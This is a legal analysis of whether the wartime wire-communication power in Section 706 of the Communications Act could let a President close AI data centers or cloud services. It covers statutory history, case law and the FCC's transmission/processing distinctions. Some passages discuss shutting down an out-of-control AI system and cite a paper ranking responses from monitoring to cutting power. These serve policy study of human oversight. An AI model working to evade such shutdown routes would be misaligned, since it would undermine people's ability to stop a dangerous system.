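# Whether Section 706 of the Communications Act reaches AI data centers and cloud services

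## What Section 706 says and why AI data centers raise a question

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the President powers over communications in wartime and some other emergencies. It appears in Title 47 of the U.S. Code as section 606, under the heading "War powers of President". Subsection (d) lets a President who has proclaimed a state or threat of war close "any facility or station for wire communication" or hand it over to a government department. Congress added this subsection in January 1942, when long-distance communication by wire meant telephones, telegraphs and undersea cables.

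Suppose a President believes that a company is training an AI model too dangerous to finish. The training run occupies one large data center. The President proclaims a threat of war and orders the building closed under Section 706. Whether the President has that power depends first on whether a building full of processors, connected by cable to one another and to the outside world, is a facility for wire communication. The Act's definition of wire communication covers the transmission of writing, signs, signals, pictures and sounds by wire or cable, along with the facilities and services incidental to it. No court appears to have decided whether a data center fits this definition.

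The case is hypothetical, but federal officials have already applied an older statute to AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic cannot check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in practice shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The department relied on export control law, and the legal-affairs site Lawfare described this as the first enforcement of export controls to govern access to an AI model.

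That order concerned access to finished models. Closing a data center is a more drastic step because it stops the machines. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system in six steps, from monitoring to cutting the electricity. The fourth step is shutting down a whole facility, which the paper assigns to the data center's operator. If the operator refuses, the remedy is a court order, which is slow. The fifth step is forcing network companies to disconnect the site, and the paper calls the legal authorities for doing so "ill-suited, untested, or both". A wartime power to close communication facilities would be relevant to either step, if it applied.

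### Two laws with the same section number

Most search results for "Section 706" are about a different law, Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. That section, codified under the heading *Advanced telecommunications incentives*, requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to encourage the spread of broadband and to check every year whether it is reaching all Americans in reasonable time. The FCC (2026) announced its latest annual review, called the Section 706 Report, on August 14 and reported that 96.9% of Americans could get a fixed connection at its benchmark speed. The 1996 section does not give anyone the power to close or seize anything.

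The wartime section was section 606 of the 1934 Act until Congress renumbered it as section 706 in 1984. The U.S. Code still uses the old number, and older documents that discuss "section 606" mean the same provision.

### The eight subsections

Subsections (a) and (b) apply only while the United States is at war. Under (a), the President may direct carriers to give priority to communications essential to national defense. The *1934 Communications Act* defines a carrier as a common carrier for hire, meaning a company that transmits other people's messages for payment. The President can issue the directions personally, through a delegate or through the FCC, and a carrier that obeys is immune from liability for favoring some traffic over the rest. Subsection (b) forbids anyone to obstruct interstate or foreign communication by force or threats of force, and lets the President use the armed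 forces to prevent this.

Subsection (c) lets the President close or take over radio facilities, and subsection (d) gives the same powers over wire facilities. Both require a proclamation, except that the President may use the radio powers without one to preserve American neutrality. In every case, the President must also judge the action necessary for national security or defense.

| | Radio power, subsection (c) | Wire power, subsection (d) |
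|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Proclamation of war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency; or the need to preserve neutrality | Proclamation of a state or threat of war involving the United States |
| Objects covered | For closing or takeover: radio stations, and devices emitting between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz that could guide navigation beyond five miles. For rule changes: any station or device capable of emitting electromagnetic radiation | Any facility or station for wire communication |
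| Permitted acts | Suspend or amend FCC rules; close the station or device and remove its equipment; authorize a government department to use or control it, with compensation | Suspend or amend FCC rules; close the facility or station and remove its equipment; authorize a government department to use or control it, with compensation |
| Time limit | No fixed end; rule changes last as long as the President sees fit | Six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if Congress so resolves |

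Subsections (c) and (d) permit nearly the same acts, but their triggers differ considerably. A hurricane could support a proclamation under (c), while (d) requires a war or the threat of one. How much that limits a President depends on what counts as a threat of war. In JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed*, a December 2025 commentary, the telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce complained that the Act defines neither "war" nor "national emergency" in a way that would restrain a President.

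The other four subsections set the terms on which a President may act. Under subsection (e), when the government uses or controls a facility, the President sets the just compensation and certifies the amount to Congress, which has to appropriate the money. An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75% of it and can sue for more. If the President valued the use of a data center at $100 million and the owner objected, the owner would receive $75 million and would have to sue for anything further.

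Subsection (f) leaves state taxation and lawful state police regulation in place, except where they affect government communications or a communication system's issue of stocks and bonds. Subsection (g) bars the President from amending FCC rules in ways the FCC itself could not. It also provides that actions taken under the wire power can't remain in effect after that power ends.

Subsection (h) makes willful disobedience a crime. An individual faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and a company faces a fine of up to $5,000. For anyone who intends to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage, the maximum rises to a $20,000 fine and 20 years in prison.

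According to the notes in the March 2026 printing of the U.S. Code, an executive order delegates the President's powers under subsections (a) and (c) through (e) to the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, a White House office. The delegation takes effect only after the President has made any proclamation and findings the section requires. In the hypothetical case, the President would proclaim the threat of war, and the Director could then issue the closure order.

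### How the wire power came into the Act

Presidential power over radio is older than the Communications Act. According to a historical note in the U.S. Code, every station license under the Radio Act of 1912 let the President close the station in time of war, public peril or disaster. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law traces Section 706 to those license terms.

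Wires came under a separate, temporary measure. In a joint resolution of July 16, 1918, the U.S. Congress authorized the President to take possession of any telegraph, telephone, marine cable or radio system for as long as "the present war" lasted. President Woodrow Wilson used this power within a week, and the federal government ran the country's telephones for a year from July 31, 1918, as Janson and Yoo recount in *The Wires Go to War*. Congress repealed the resolution on July 11, 1919, in an act that returned the telegraph and telephone systems to their owners.

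When Congress wrote the Communications Act in 1934, it applied the rules on priority and obstruction, in subsections (a) and (b), to both wire and radio. It limited the power to close stations or take them over, in subsection (c), to radio.

Government lawyers noticed this difference between radio and cables before the United States entered World War II. In June 1941, Assistant Solicitor General Charles Fahy advised on whether the President could stop harmful messages from leaving the country. His Justice Department opinion, *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States* (1941), concluded that the 1934 Act gave the President ample power over radio stations, but that neither it nor any other statute gave him comparable emergency power over cables. Fahy believed the President could still act as Commander in Chief, but thought legislation desirable "to put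 the matter beyond doubt".

On December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt issued an executive order on the use and control of radio stations. On December 18, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce recommended in *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) that the President be given substantially the same power over wires. The committee explained that "wire, as here used, includes cables."

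The committee's main reason was speed, since the Army or Navy might need a line closed or handed over at once and negotiating a contract takes time. Having many owners to negotiate with would add to the delay. Several thousand independent telephone companies controlled their own facilities, and businesses that were not common carriers owned thousands of miles of wire. The committee also thought that control of radio would accomplish little without control of wire, since many routes used both and a sender could often switch from one to the other. It wrote that no agency planned to take over communication systems in general and that the power was meant for "particular instances".

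The bill became law on January 26, 1942. It added the wire power as subsection (d), moved the existing compensation rule to (e), and added the limits in (f) and (g). After the war, Congress set July 25, 1947 as the date the declared wars and the emergencies of 1939 and 1941 ended for purposes of this section, so a President today would need a new proclamation.

The U.S. Congress made the last substantive change in October 1951. It extended the radio power to devices that an enemy might use for navigation, required the President to find that a radio measure is necessary for security or defense before taking it, and added the penalties in subsection (h). It did not change the wire power in subsection (d), which still has its January 1942 wording. The fines in (h) have not changed since 1951.

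### What a data center physically is

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the electrical, cooling and network equipment needed to run them continuously. Some companies own their data centers, while others lease space (called colocation) or machines in someone else's building. Power comes from the grid, usually with backup on site. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

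Data moves over separate cables from power. Inside a rack, short copper cables connect neighboring machines. Optical fiber, thin strands of glass that carry pulses of light, usually covers the longer distances between racks and between halls. Switches, which are specialized computers, pass each piece of data toward the right machine. At the edge of the building, the internal network connects to outside fiber, which may belong to a telecommunications carrier or to the data center's operator. AI data centers depend on those outside fiber networks to move data in and out, as Asad Ramzanali told the Senate Commerce Committee in July (*Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026).

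A training cluster is a large group of linked processors that a developer uses to create or improve an AI model. Meta used about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors to train one version of its Llama 3 model. Each processor takes a share of the training data and calculates how the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, should change. The processors then combine their results over the internal network, update the weights and start on the next batch of data, repeating the process for weeks or months. A break in the internal network can stall the whole run.

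Training depends less on the connection to the outside. Engineers use it to bring in training data, monitor the run from their offices and copy the finished weights elsewhere. Once the data is on site, the training loop can continue for some time without that connection. If a developer spreads one run over several buildings, though, the loop depends on the fiber between them, because the processors use it to exchange results.

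An inference service runs a trained model. A user's question travels over the Internet to a data center, where processors compute an answer and send it back. The service uses this outside connection constantly and cannot reach its customers without it. Serving a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run a given model are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites able to produce it. The same building can be used for both training and inference.

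A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area from which a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google rents out computing, storage and networking. Providers commonly divide a region into sites with independent power and link them by fiber, so that a fire or power failure at one does not stop the others. Computers in the same building may store a hospital's records, serve a retailer's website and train an AI company's model, and smaller customers often share a single machine.

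Leasing also means the company running an AI system may not own the hardware, and it may not have made the model either. In Colgan and colleagues' main scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a model from its developer, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center. The developer controls neither the adapted system nor the machines it runs on. If a President ordered the data center closed, the order would affect the landlord, which had no part in making or operating the system, and every other tenant.

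## What "facility or station for wire communication" means

Congress never defined the whole phrase. It defined "wire communication" in the Act's definitions, now 47 U.S.C. § 153, and left "facility" with its ordinary meaning. The definition is one long sentence, which this section divides into four parts, using the official text on govinfo, the Government Publishing Office's website. A good first test of the definition is the stock ticker, a machine in a broker's office that printed share prices on paper tape as they came in over a telegraph line.

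| Words of the definition | What they require | The stock ticker |
|---|---|---|
| "the transmission of writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" | Someone or something sends a message in some form | The stock exchange sends prices as electrical pulses |
| "by aid of wire, cable, or other like connection" | The message travels along a physical line | A telegraph line carries the pulses |
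| "between the points of origin and reception of such transmission" | The line connects a sending end to a receiving end | The line runs from the exchange to the broker's office |
| "all instrumentalities, facilities, apparatus, and services" that are "incidental to such transmission" | Equipment and services that go with the transmission count as part of it | The machine turns the pulses into printed prices |

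A telephone exchange, the building where operators or switches connect one caller's line to another's, is an even easier case because everything in it exists to carry calls between callers.

In *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al*, Circuit Judge Edwards (2005) traced the definition's wording to the original 1934 text of the Act, and the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (1994) has it in the same form. When Congress added the wire power in January 1942, it used a term it had defined more than seven years earlier.

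### Signals, cables and end points

The words "of all kinds" may modify only "sounds", the last item in the list. This matters little, because "signs" and "signals" appear without restriction, and the pulses that computers exchange are signals in any ordinary sense. The definition doesn't require a person at either end. Someone arguing for a limit could reply that Congress was defining "communication", a word that suggests people with something to tell each other. A burglar alarm wired to a guard company's office weakens that argument, because nobody composes its message, yet it is hard to call the message anything but a signal sent by wire.

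A line that supplies a building with electricity probably falls outside the definition, even though it is a wire between two points, because it carries energy but no message. The Act has a separate term for the transmission of energy by radio and applies to that as well as to communication, but it has no matching term for energy sent by wire.

The phrase "cable, or other like connection" is broad enough to include optical fiber, even though fiber was still decades away in 1934. The Supreme Court has applied the Act to newer technology before. In 1968, as Edwards recounts, it had no doubt that cable television systems involved interstate communication by wire or radio, although Congress had given the FCC no express authority over them.

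The definition sets no minimum distance between the "points of origin and reception", and both points may belong to the same owner. Section 152(a) may impose a limit, because it applies the Act to interstate and foreign communication, and a signal that passes from one machine to its neighbor never leaves the state. It is unclear whether that limit governs the wire power in Section 706. Subsection (b) forbids people to obstruct "interstate or foreign communication by radio or wire", but subsection (d), which contains the power to close wire facilities, has no such words. The government could argue that Congress left them out on purpose, and the owner could answer that a limit on the whole Act does not need to be repeated. The dispute would matter only if the government relied on a building's internal wiring alone, since almost any building with an outside line handles some interstate traffic.

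The remaining words are "facility or station". The Act defines "station" as a radio station, but that meaning doesn't fit the phrase "station for wire communication", and the Act's definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires". In ordinary use, a station could be a telegraph office or the place where an undersea cable comes ashore. It could also be very small. The Act defines telephone toll service as service "between stations in different exchange areas", where a station is apparently a customer's telephone. A facility is presumably larger, since subsection (d) lets the President remove "its apparatus and equipment" and so treats it as an installation that contains equipment.

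### The broad reading

A lawyer who wanted subsection (d) to cover any building full of networked computers could argue as follows:

1. The pulses that pass between computers are signals, and copper or fiber carries them.
2. Every computer that sends or receives those signals is a point of origin or reception.
3. Equipment that receives, forwards or delivers the signals is incidental to their transmission, so it is part of wire communication by definition.
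4. A building that holds such equipment, and could not do its work without it, is a facility for wire communication.
5. Subsection (d) covers "any" such facility, whoever owns it and whatever else happens there.

On this argument the President may close the building as a whole, including machines that do nothing but calculate.

The claims about signals and end points follow fairly directly from the definition. The claim about equipment has some direct support, because the definition gives "the receipt, forwarding, and delivery of communications" as examples of what is incidental. The claim that ownership doesn't matter is also fairly strong. Congress limited the President's priority orders in subsection (a) to "any carrier subject to this chapter", but it did not use those words in (d). It also did not return to the 1918 wording, which listed telegraph, telephone, marine cable and radio systems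 by name.

Most of the difficulty is in extending the phrase from the equipment to the building. A defender of the broad reading might argue that wire communication includes incidental facilities, so a building that houses them is a facility *for* them, and therefore for wire communication. But the same reasoning can be repeated indefinitely. A power plant that supplies the building would also qualify, and so would the water main that feeds its cooling system. Congress can hardly have meant the phrase to work like that.

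### The narrow reading

The alternative reading starts with the word "for", which ordinarily indicates a purpose. A hospital's switchboard is a facility for telephone calls, but nobody would call the hospital itself one, even if it has a telephone beside every bed and its doctors could not work without them.

The word "incidental" also supports the narrow reading, under which it covers things that serve a transmission but not things that benefit from one. A messenger who delivers a telegram is incidental to it, but a steel mill that receives an order by telegram is not, even if the mill would stand idle without such orders. The examples in the definition (receipt, forwarding and delivery) are all steps in getting a message to its recipient. The words "among other things" leave the list open, but a steel mill would fit poorly in it.

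Both readings cover the ticker and its telegraph line. The narrow reading excludes the rest of the office because the brokers' business is buying and selling shares, and the wire serves that business. The broad reading includes the whole office because the brokers could not trade without current prices.

The narrow reading also has a problem, because "for" does not mean "only for" or even "mainly for". A newspaper building in the 1940s might have held telegraph printers, a printing press and a hundred reporters, and sending and receiving news by wire would have been one of its purposes. A judge who accepted that "for" refers to purpose would still have to decide whether one purpose among several is enough, and the Act contains no test for that.

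The judge would also have to decide what counts as the facility. If it is the printer room, the President may close that room but not the rest of the newspaper. This seems the most natural result for a building with mixed uses, and it still gives the President considerable power, because a newspaper without its wires could go on printing but would have very little foreign news.

### Any two computers joined by a cable

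Taken literally, the broad reading has almost no limit. If two computers are connected by a cable that lets one send signals to the other, the room that holds them is a facility for wire communication. So is an office with a wired printer, or a house whose thermostat sends signals to the boiler along a wire. Under this reading, after proclaiming a threat of war, the President could close nearly any building in the United States if he judged it necessary for national security and defense.

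This problem existed before computers, though they made it much larger. A household telephone in 1942 was already an apparatus for receiving communications by wire, so if equipment turns the building around it into a facility, Congress gave Franklin Roosevelt power over every home with a telephone.

The words "for wire communication" determine which buildings the power covers. If they cover practically every building, Congress could have left them out and written "any building". Someone defending the broad reading could accept such broad coverage, since legislators writing less than two weeks after Pearl Harbor may have preferred to grant too much power. Congress did require a proclamation and a presidential judgment of necessity, and it set a time limit, but these conditions govern only when the President may act and for how long.

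This is a strong objection to the literal version of the broad reading. It is a weaker objection to a more modest version, in which a building qualifies only if sending and receiving signals is a large part of what it does. That version would exclude the house and the office with a printer, but a court would have to decide what counts as a large part without help from the text.

### The clue in the FCC's rules

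A form of the phrase appears in all three numbered parts of subsection (d), as printed in the U.S. Code's *War powers of President* (2010). Part (1) concerns FCC rules "applicable to any or all facilities or stations for wire communication", part (2) concerns the closing of "any facility or station for wire communication", and part (3) concerns the takeover of "any such facility or station".

Congress used the phrase twice in one sentence, so it presumably means the same thing both times. If the facilities in part (1) are the kind the FCC writes rules for, the facilities that the President may close probably are too. Subsection (g) slightly supports this reading, because it stops the President from making any rule change that the FCC could not lawfully make. On this argument, the phrase covers a telephone exchange but not a steel mill, because the FCC has never had rules for steelmaking.

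This argument may be weak, because a power to suspend whatever rules apply to a class of facilities does not imply that every facility in the class has rules. For example, if a city let its mayor suspend the parking rules on any street, the word "street" would still include streets with no parking rules.

Subsection (d) borrows its structure from the radio power in subsection (c), which already let the President suspend FCC rules for stations and then close the stations. The radio stations under FCC rules and those the President could close were nearly the same, because the Act required private operators to get a license for their transmitters. The Act required no such license for a private wire. The drafters may have carried the reference to FCC rules over from radio without intending it as a limit.

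Even if it is a limit, it isn't a limit to carriers. Section 152(a) applies the Act to "all persons engaged within the United States in such communication", which includes people who send messages for themselves as well as companies that carry messages for hire. The FCC's power over them depends on other provisions, including those in which Congress later distinguished transmitting information from processing it.

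### What the House committee had in mind

House Report 1546, the December 1941 report recommending the bill, is good evidence that the power was not limited to carriers. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce cited the private wires of "non-common-carrier companies which are engaged in other businesses" as one reason for the bill. The committee named none of these companies, but railroads are a likely example, since many ran their own telegraph lines beside the track. A bill that covered only carriers would not have reached these private wires, so they would not have been a reason to pass it.

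But the committee was talking about the wires. It described companies in other businesses that owned "wire facilities", and it did not suggest that a railroad's repair shops became wire facilities because a telegraph line ended there. The passage settles that a company in another business can own a wire facility, but it leaves open what purpose a facility must serve to count as one. A modern company that runs private fiber between its own buildings is in much the same position as the railroad, so its fiber seems to be covered. The committee never had to decide whether the buildings are covered too.

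The committee's remark that wire "includes cables" adds less than it might seem to, because the definition already included the word "cable." In 1941 the obvious worry was undersea cables, over which the Justice Department had found no emergency power like the one for radio. The remark does suggest that the committee cared more about what a line could do than what it was called, which gives some support to the argument that fiber counts.

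The committee argued that the President needed control of both wire and radio because they were "inextricably linked", which is an argument about how messages get from place to place. The officials behind the bill had the same concern. The Defense Communications Board, which favored it, consisted of the FCC's chairman, the Army's Chief Signal Officer, the Director of Naval Communications, an assistant secretary of state responsible for international communications and an assistant secretary of the Treasury responsible for enforcement. Nothing in the report concerns what people at either end of the line might do with a message once they had it. But nobody in 1941 was running a computing business over telephone lines, so the omission may show only that the question had not come up.

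The committee's assurance that no agency planned to take over communication systems in general is weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerned what officials intended in 1941. The committee put no words into the bill confining a later President to "particular instances". An appendix to its report reprints President Wilson's July 1918 proclamation taking possession of every telegraph and telephone system in the country, including "all materials and supplies". The committee did choose a smaller unit than Congress had used that year. The 1918 resolution referred to systems "or any part thereof", while the 1942 law refers to a single facility or station. That wording suits an order against one site, but "any or all" in part (1) shows that the drafters could also imagine orders covering everything.

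### Six weeks in Congress

Congress passed the bill quickly, leaving little time to argue about definitions. According to the House of Representatives' *House Calendar 77th Congress*, the House passed it on December 19, 1941, the day after the committee reported it. The Senate committee reported it on January 7, 1942, the Senate passed it on January 19, and Roosevelt signed it a week later. *Wire communication. Amending Federal communications act so as to include wire communications*, the Senate committee's report submitted by Senator Wheeler (1942), is five pages long.

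Members did change the bill. As introduced, it put the six-month limit in the middle of the clause on FCC rules, and a reader could have taken the limit to apply only to that clause. The House committee moved it to the front, where it also governs closing and takeover. Subsection (g) is not in the committee's version. The calendar records no Senate amendments, so the House apparently added the subsection on the floor on December 19.

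These changes limited how long the power lasts and what the President can do with FCC rules. The phrase "any facility or station for wire communication" was in the bill from the start and did not change. That could mean that everyone thought the phrase was clear, or that nobody considered its limits. The committee wrote that it had received "compelling evidence" of the need for the power but did not describe that evidence. A lawyer would also look for an explanation in the Senate report and the floor proceedings of December 19 and January 19.

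### A court reads the definition: the television receiver

The most useful court decision on the definition is *American Library Association v. FCC*, a 2005 case unrelated to war. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had to decide whether a television set is part of a communication after the broadcast has ended.

The dispute was about the broadcast flag, a digital code that a station could insert into its programs. In November 2003 the FCC ordered manufacturers to ensure that digital television receivers made on or after July 1, 2005 could recognize the flag. The order also covered computers that could pick up broadcasts. A receiver that found the flag would prevent its owner from redistributing the program. The flag had no effect on the broadcast itself. Nine organizations representing libraries and consumers sued. They gave the example of a university library in North Carolina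 that helped a professor put short clips from a Spanish-language show online, behind a password, for distance-learning students.

The FCC could not point to any provision that gave it power over what viewers did with a program after receiving it, so it relied on ancillary jurisdiction, a power to make rules that support its assigned duties. This power applies only if the subject of a rule falls within the Act's general coverage of wire and radio communication and the rule reasonably serves one of those duties. To meet the first condition, the FCC cited the definitions of radio communication and wire communication, which both include apparatus for the receipt of messages. It argued that a television is such an apparatus and is therefore covered at all times.

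The court unanimously rejected this. Edwards called it "a completely implausible construction" of the Act. He wrote that the definitions include only apparatus incidental to transmission, and that a set is no longer part of a transmission once it has finished receiving the program. At most, the FCC had general authority over receiving equipment "while those apparatus are engaged in communication".

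Edwards gave several reasons beyond the wording. The FCC's view would have left its general jurisdiction with no meaningful limit, and the agency had never claimed such a power in some seventy years. Congress had also passed separate laws on receivers, which would have made little sense if the FCC already had general authority over them. These laws were meant to ensure that sets could pick up all television channels (1962) and to protect home electronics from radio interference (1982). Edwards also cited a 1972 decision in a case where residents had asked the FCC to step in because the unfinished Sears Tower in Chicago would cause ghost images on their televisions. The appeals court held that the FCC's jurisdiction does not extend to everything that affects communications.

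For the wire power, the most relevant part of the decision is its reading of "incidental", which requires more than some connection with communication. An argument that a building is covered merely because its computers can receive signals would face the same objection as the FCC's argument about televisions.

The decision also gives some support to the view that data centers are covered. The court accepted that a television is covered while it is receiving a broadcast, even though it is at the receiving end and belongs to a private household. By that logic, a computer is covered while it is receiving data, and many computers receive data around the clock. If the only test were whether the equipment is communicating at a given moment, a busy data center would pass it far more often than a television would.

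That test fits subsection (d) badly in any case. The FCC's jurisdiction depended on whether something was communication, while the President's power depends on whether something is a facility *for* communication, which it can be even when idle. A telephone exchange is still a telephone exchange during a power cut. If a facility had to be in use to count, the President would lose his authority over an exchange as soon as he closed it, and could not then use his power to remove its equipment.

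The court's attention to what the order controlled carries over better. The flag rules regulated what a television could do with a program after receiving it, not how the program reached the set. A President who orders a company to disconnect a building's outside cables is controlling transmission, but ordering the company to stop processing data that arrived last week is closer to what the FCC tried to do in 2003.

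The government would have a good answer to part of this. The FCC lost partly because it had no specific statute behind its rules, which the court called "ancillary to nothing". A President acting under Section 706 would have one that mentions closing facilities and removing their equipment. Judges may also read a wartime power more generously than an agency's claim over consumer electronics. But Section 706 still depends on the general definition, and the government would have to explain why "incidental to such transmission" should mean more in subsection (d) than it meant for a television set. It could start with the opening words of the definitions, "unless the context otherwise requires".

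## How communications law separates transmission from data processing

Regulators faced an early version of the data center question in the 1960s, when companies began renting out time on large computers. A customer could use a machine in another city through a terminal on a telephone line. An engineer might type in the dimensions of a bridge, and the computer would send back stress calculations over the same line. The telephone company was plainly a carrier under the Communications Act. If the computer company was one too, it would have to file its prices with the FCC and offer service on reasonable terms to anyone who asked.

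Telephone companies also wanted to sell computing services. A company with a local monopoly could make telephone customers pay the costs of its computer business, or give rival computer companies worse lines. So the FCC had to decide which uses of a computer to regulate, and on what terms carriers could sell the rest. It did so in three long proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries, with main decisions in 1971, 1980 and 1986.

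### The Computer Inquiries

In 1971 the FCC defined data processing as the use of a computer for storing, retrieving, sorting, merging and calculating data. It distinguished this from message switching, in which a computer directs a message from one point to another without changing its content. Message switching for the public remained regulated. When a company sold a service that combined the two, the FCC looked at the service's main purpose. It left the whole service unregulated if the switching was incidental to the processing, and regulated the whole service if the processing was incidental to the switching.

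The engineer's bridge calculation was data processing even though it involved a telephone line. The FCC distinguished local data processing, which used no communication line to serve the customer, from remote-access data processing, which did, but it regulated neither. Its main reason was that new firms were entering the market easily and competing for customers. Carriers with more than $1 million in annual revenue could offer data processing only through a separate company with its own accounts, officers, staff and equipment.

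The main-purpose test worked badly once computers spread beyond the central machine room. In the mid-1970s AT&T wanted to rent out a terminal called the Dataspeed 40/4, which could store and edit text before sending it. FCC staff rejected the plan because they considered this data processing, but the commissioners overruled them. As more equipment could both compute and communicate, the FCC might have to settle each dispute separately.

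The 1980 decision replaced the main-purpose test with a distinction between basic and enhanced services. A basic service only transmits the customer's information and delivers it unchanged. An enhanced service uses a carrier's lines but adds computer processing that does at least one of three things: it acts on the content, format, code or protocol of the customer's information, gives the customer different or additional information, or lets the customer interact with stored information. The bridge calculation is an enhanced service because it gives the engineer stress figures that were not in the data the engineer sent.

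The FCC continued to apply carrier regulation to basic services but not to any enhanced service, however large its communications component. It again cited competition, and it observed that companies tailored many enhanced services to particular customers, whereas a common carrier offers the same service to everyone. Dividing the enhanced category further would have revived the old disputes, and regulating all of it could have subjected much of the computer industry to rules written for telephone monopolies.

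In 1986 the FCC kept these definitions but let AT&T and the regional Bell companies sell enhanced services without using a separate company, if they gave competitors equal access to their networks. A federal appeals court rejected large parts of this scheme in 1990 and found fault with its replacement in 1994, but both rulings left the distinction between basic and enhanced services in place.

In *The Federal Computer Commission* (2005), the legal scholar Kevin Werbach disputes the common view that computing developed without FCC involvement. The agency had set rules for attaching outside devices to the telephone network since 1968, and it used the Computer Inquiries to help the young computer industry by controlling how carriers dealt with it. Computer companies were "unregulated" in the sense that they were free of the duties the Act imposes on carriers.

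### Outside carrier regulation but still communication by wire

Title II of the Act sets out the duties of common carriers. Title I is broader. It contains the definitions and section 152(a), which extends the Act to all interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio. A service can therefore fall outside Title II but within Title I. The FCC may have ancillary jurisdiction over such a service, which is the power to regulate it in support of the agency's other responsibilities under the Act. The FCC failed to establish this jurisdiction over television receivers.

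Two court decisions tested how far that power extended into computing. In *GTE Service Corp. v. FCC* (1973), telephone companies challenged the separate-company rules before the federal appeals court in New York. The court upheld most of them, because a carrier's computer ventures could harm its telephone service or raise its prices. But it struck down the rules that barred the new companies from using the parent carrier's name and barred carriers from buying data processing from their own affiliates. The FCC had adopted these two rules to protect competition in data processing, a market the court considered outside the agency's responsibility.

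In *Computer and Communications Industry Association v. FCC* (1982), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the 1980 decision and agreed that the FCC did not have to treat enhanced services as common carriage. It also held that the FCC could use its ancillary jurisdiction to make AT&T sell them through a separate company, since AT&T's prices for ordinary telephone service might otherwise be distorted. The second holding suggests that enhanced services are at least partly communication by wire, because ancillary jurisdiction covers only subjects within Title I. The FCC had taken the same view in its 1980 decision because these services send signals over the interstate network.

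Later cases also suggest that Internet access can be communication by wire or radio even when carrier rules don't apply to it. In *Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court let the FCC exempt cable companies' Internet service from carrier duties, but said the FCC could still regulate the providers under its general jurisdiction over interstate and foreign communications. In 2010, Comcast defeated an FCC order about its treatment of file-sharing traffic, but it conceded during the case that its Internet service was communication by wire. In *Off the Hook*, Werbach (2010) wrote that the Internet "demonstrably involves" communication by wire or radio, though carrier rules did not apply to it.

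Section 706(d) refers to wire communication, the broader Title I term, so a data center's owner can't avoid the President's power over wire communication just by showing that the FCC has never regulated its services. The law professor David Opderbeck also connects the President's power to the FCC's jurisdiction.

When an engineer sends figures to a computer over a telephone line, the line carries a wire communication, and so does the equipment that receives the question and returns the answer. Neither appeals court had to decide whether the calculation in between is also part of that communication. The 1973 case concerned carriers that wanted to enter a new business, and the 1982 case concerned AT&T, whose telephone customers gave the FCC a reason to act. Neither case involved an order to an independent computer company to stop calculating.

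Government lawyers would cite the 1982 case to argue that a service can consist largely of computing and still come within the Act. The owner would cite the 1973 case, where the court accepted rules aimed at protecting communications but rejected rules aimed at data processing itself. An order to stop a training run because of what the finished model might do looks more like the rejected kind. The government could give the same answer as in the television case, that the FCC's power was only implied and the President's is express.

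### The 1996 definitions applied to cloud computing and AI

Congress wrote a version of the FCC's distinction into the Act in 1996. It defined "telecommunications" as transmission of information that the user chooses, between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". A telecommunications service offers this for a fee to the public, or to classes of users broad enough to amount to the public. An information service offers a "capability" for doing things such as generating, storing, transforming, processing and retrieving information "via telecommunications". Werbach explains that these categories correspond to the FCC's basic and enhanced services.

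The definitions classify what a company offers its customers, so one building can contain several categories, along with activities that belong to none.

| Activity | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A carrier sells private lines between data centers to any business that wants them | Telecommunications service | The line delivers the customer's data unchanged |
| A cloud provider rents out storage and computing over the Internet | Information service | Customers store, process and retrieve information |
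| An AI company runs a model that answers users' questions | Information service | The model generates information, and users receive it over a network |
| A landlord leases floor space and power for other companies' computers | Neither | The landlord offers space, with no transmission or processing of its own |
| A developer trains a model on its own machines for its own use | Neither | The developer offers nothing to customers at this stage |

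Inference closely fits the definition of an information service, since "generating" and "transforming" information fairly describe what a language model does with a question. It is very hard to describe inference as telecommunications, because a user who sends a ten-word question and gets back a thousand words of computer code has not received the same information in the same form.

Cloud computing is a little harder to classify. A customer who copies a file from one cloud region to another expects it to arrive unaltered, so the copying, taken alone, looks like telecommunications. But the provider usually sells it together with storage and computing. In *Brand X*, the Supreme Court allowed the FCC to treat transmission as part of an information service when customers buy the combination as a single product. A provider that sold the transmission separately to any customer would have a weaker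 claim to that treatment.

Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* takes a more restrictive view. The consumer group argues that AI is not even an information service now that home Internet access has lost its status as a telecommunications service, because AI companies no longer offer their products "via telecommunications". If that is right, AI also lies beyond the FCC's ancillary jurisdiction. But the definition uses the term "telecommunications", which is a kind of transmission, rather than "telecommunications service", which is a way of selling that transmission. Packets that cross a cable company's network unchanged still seem to be telecommunications, even if the Internet access sold to the customer is not a telecommunications service.

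Even if the group is right about the 1996 term, that would not settle what Section 706 covers. When Congress added the new categories, it kept the Act's 1934 definition of wire communication and did not rewrite subsection (d) to use the new terms. The wire power doesn't require an offer to the public or a fee. A developer that trains a model for itself may therefore fall under the wire power even though it falls outside both 1996 categories.

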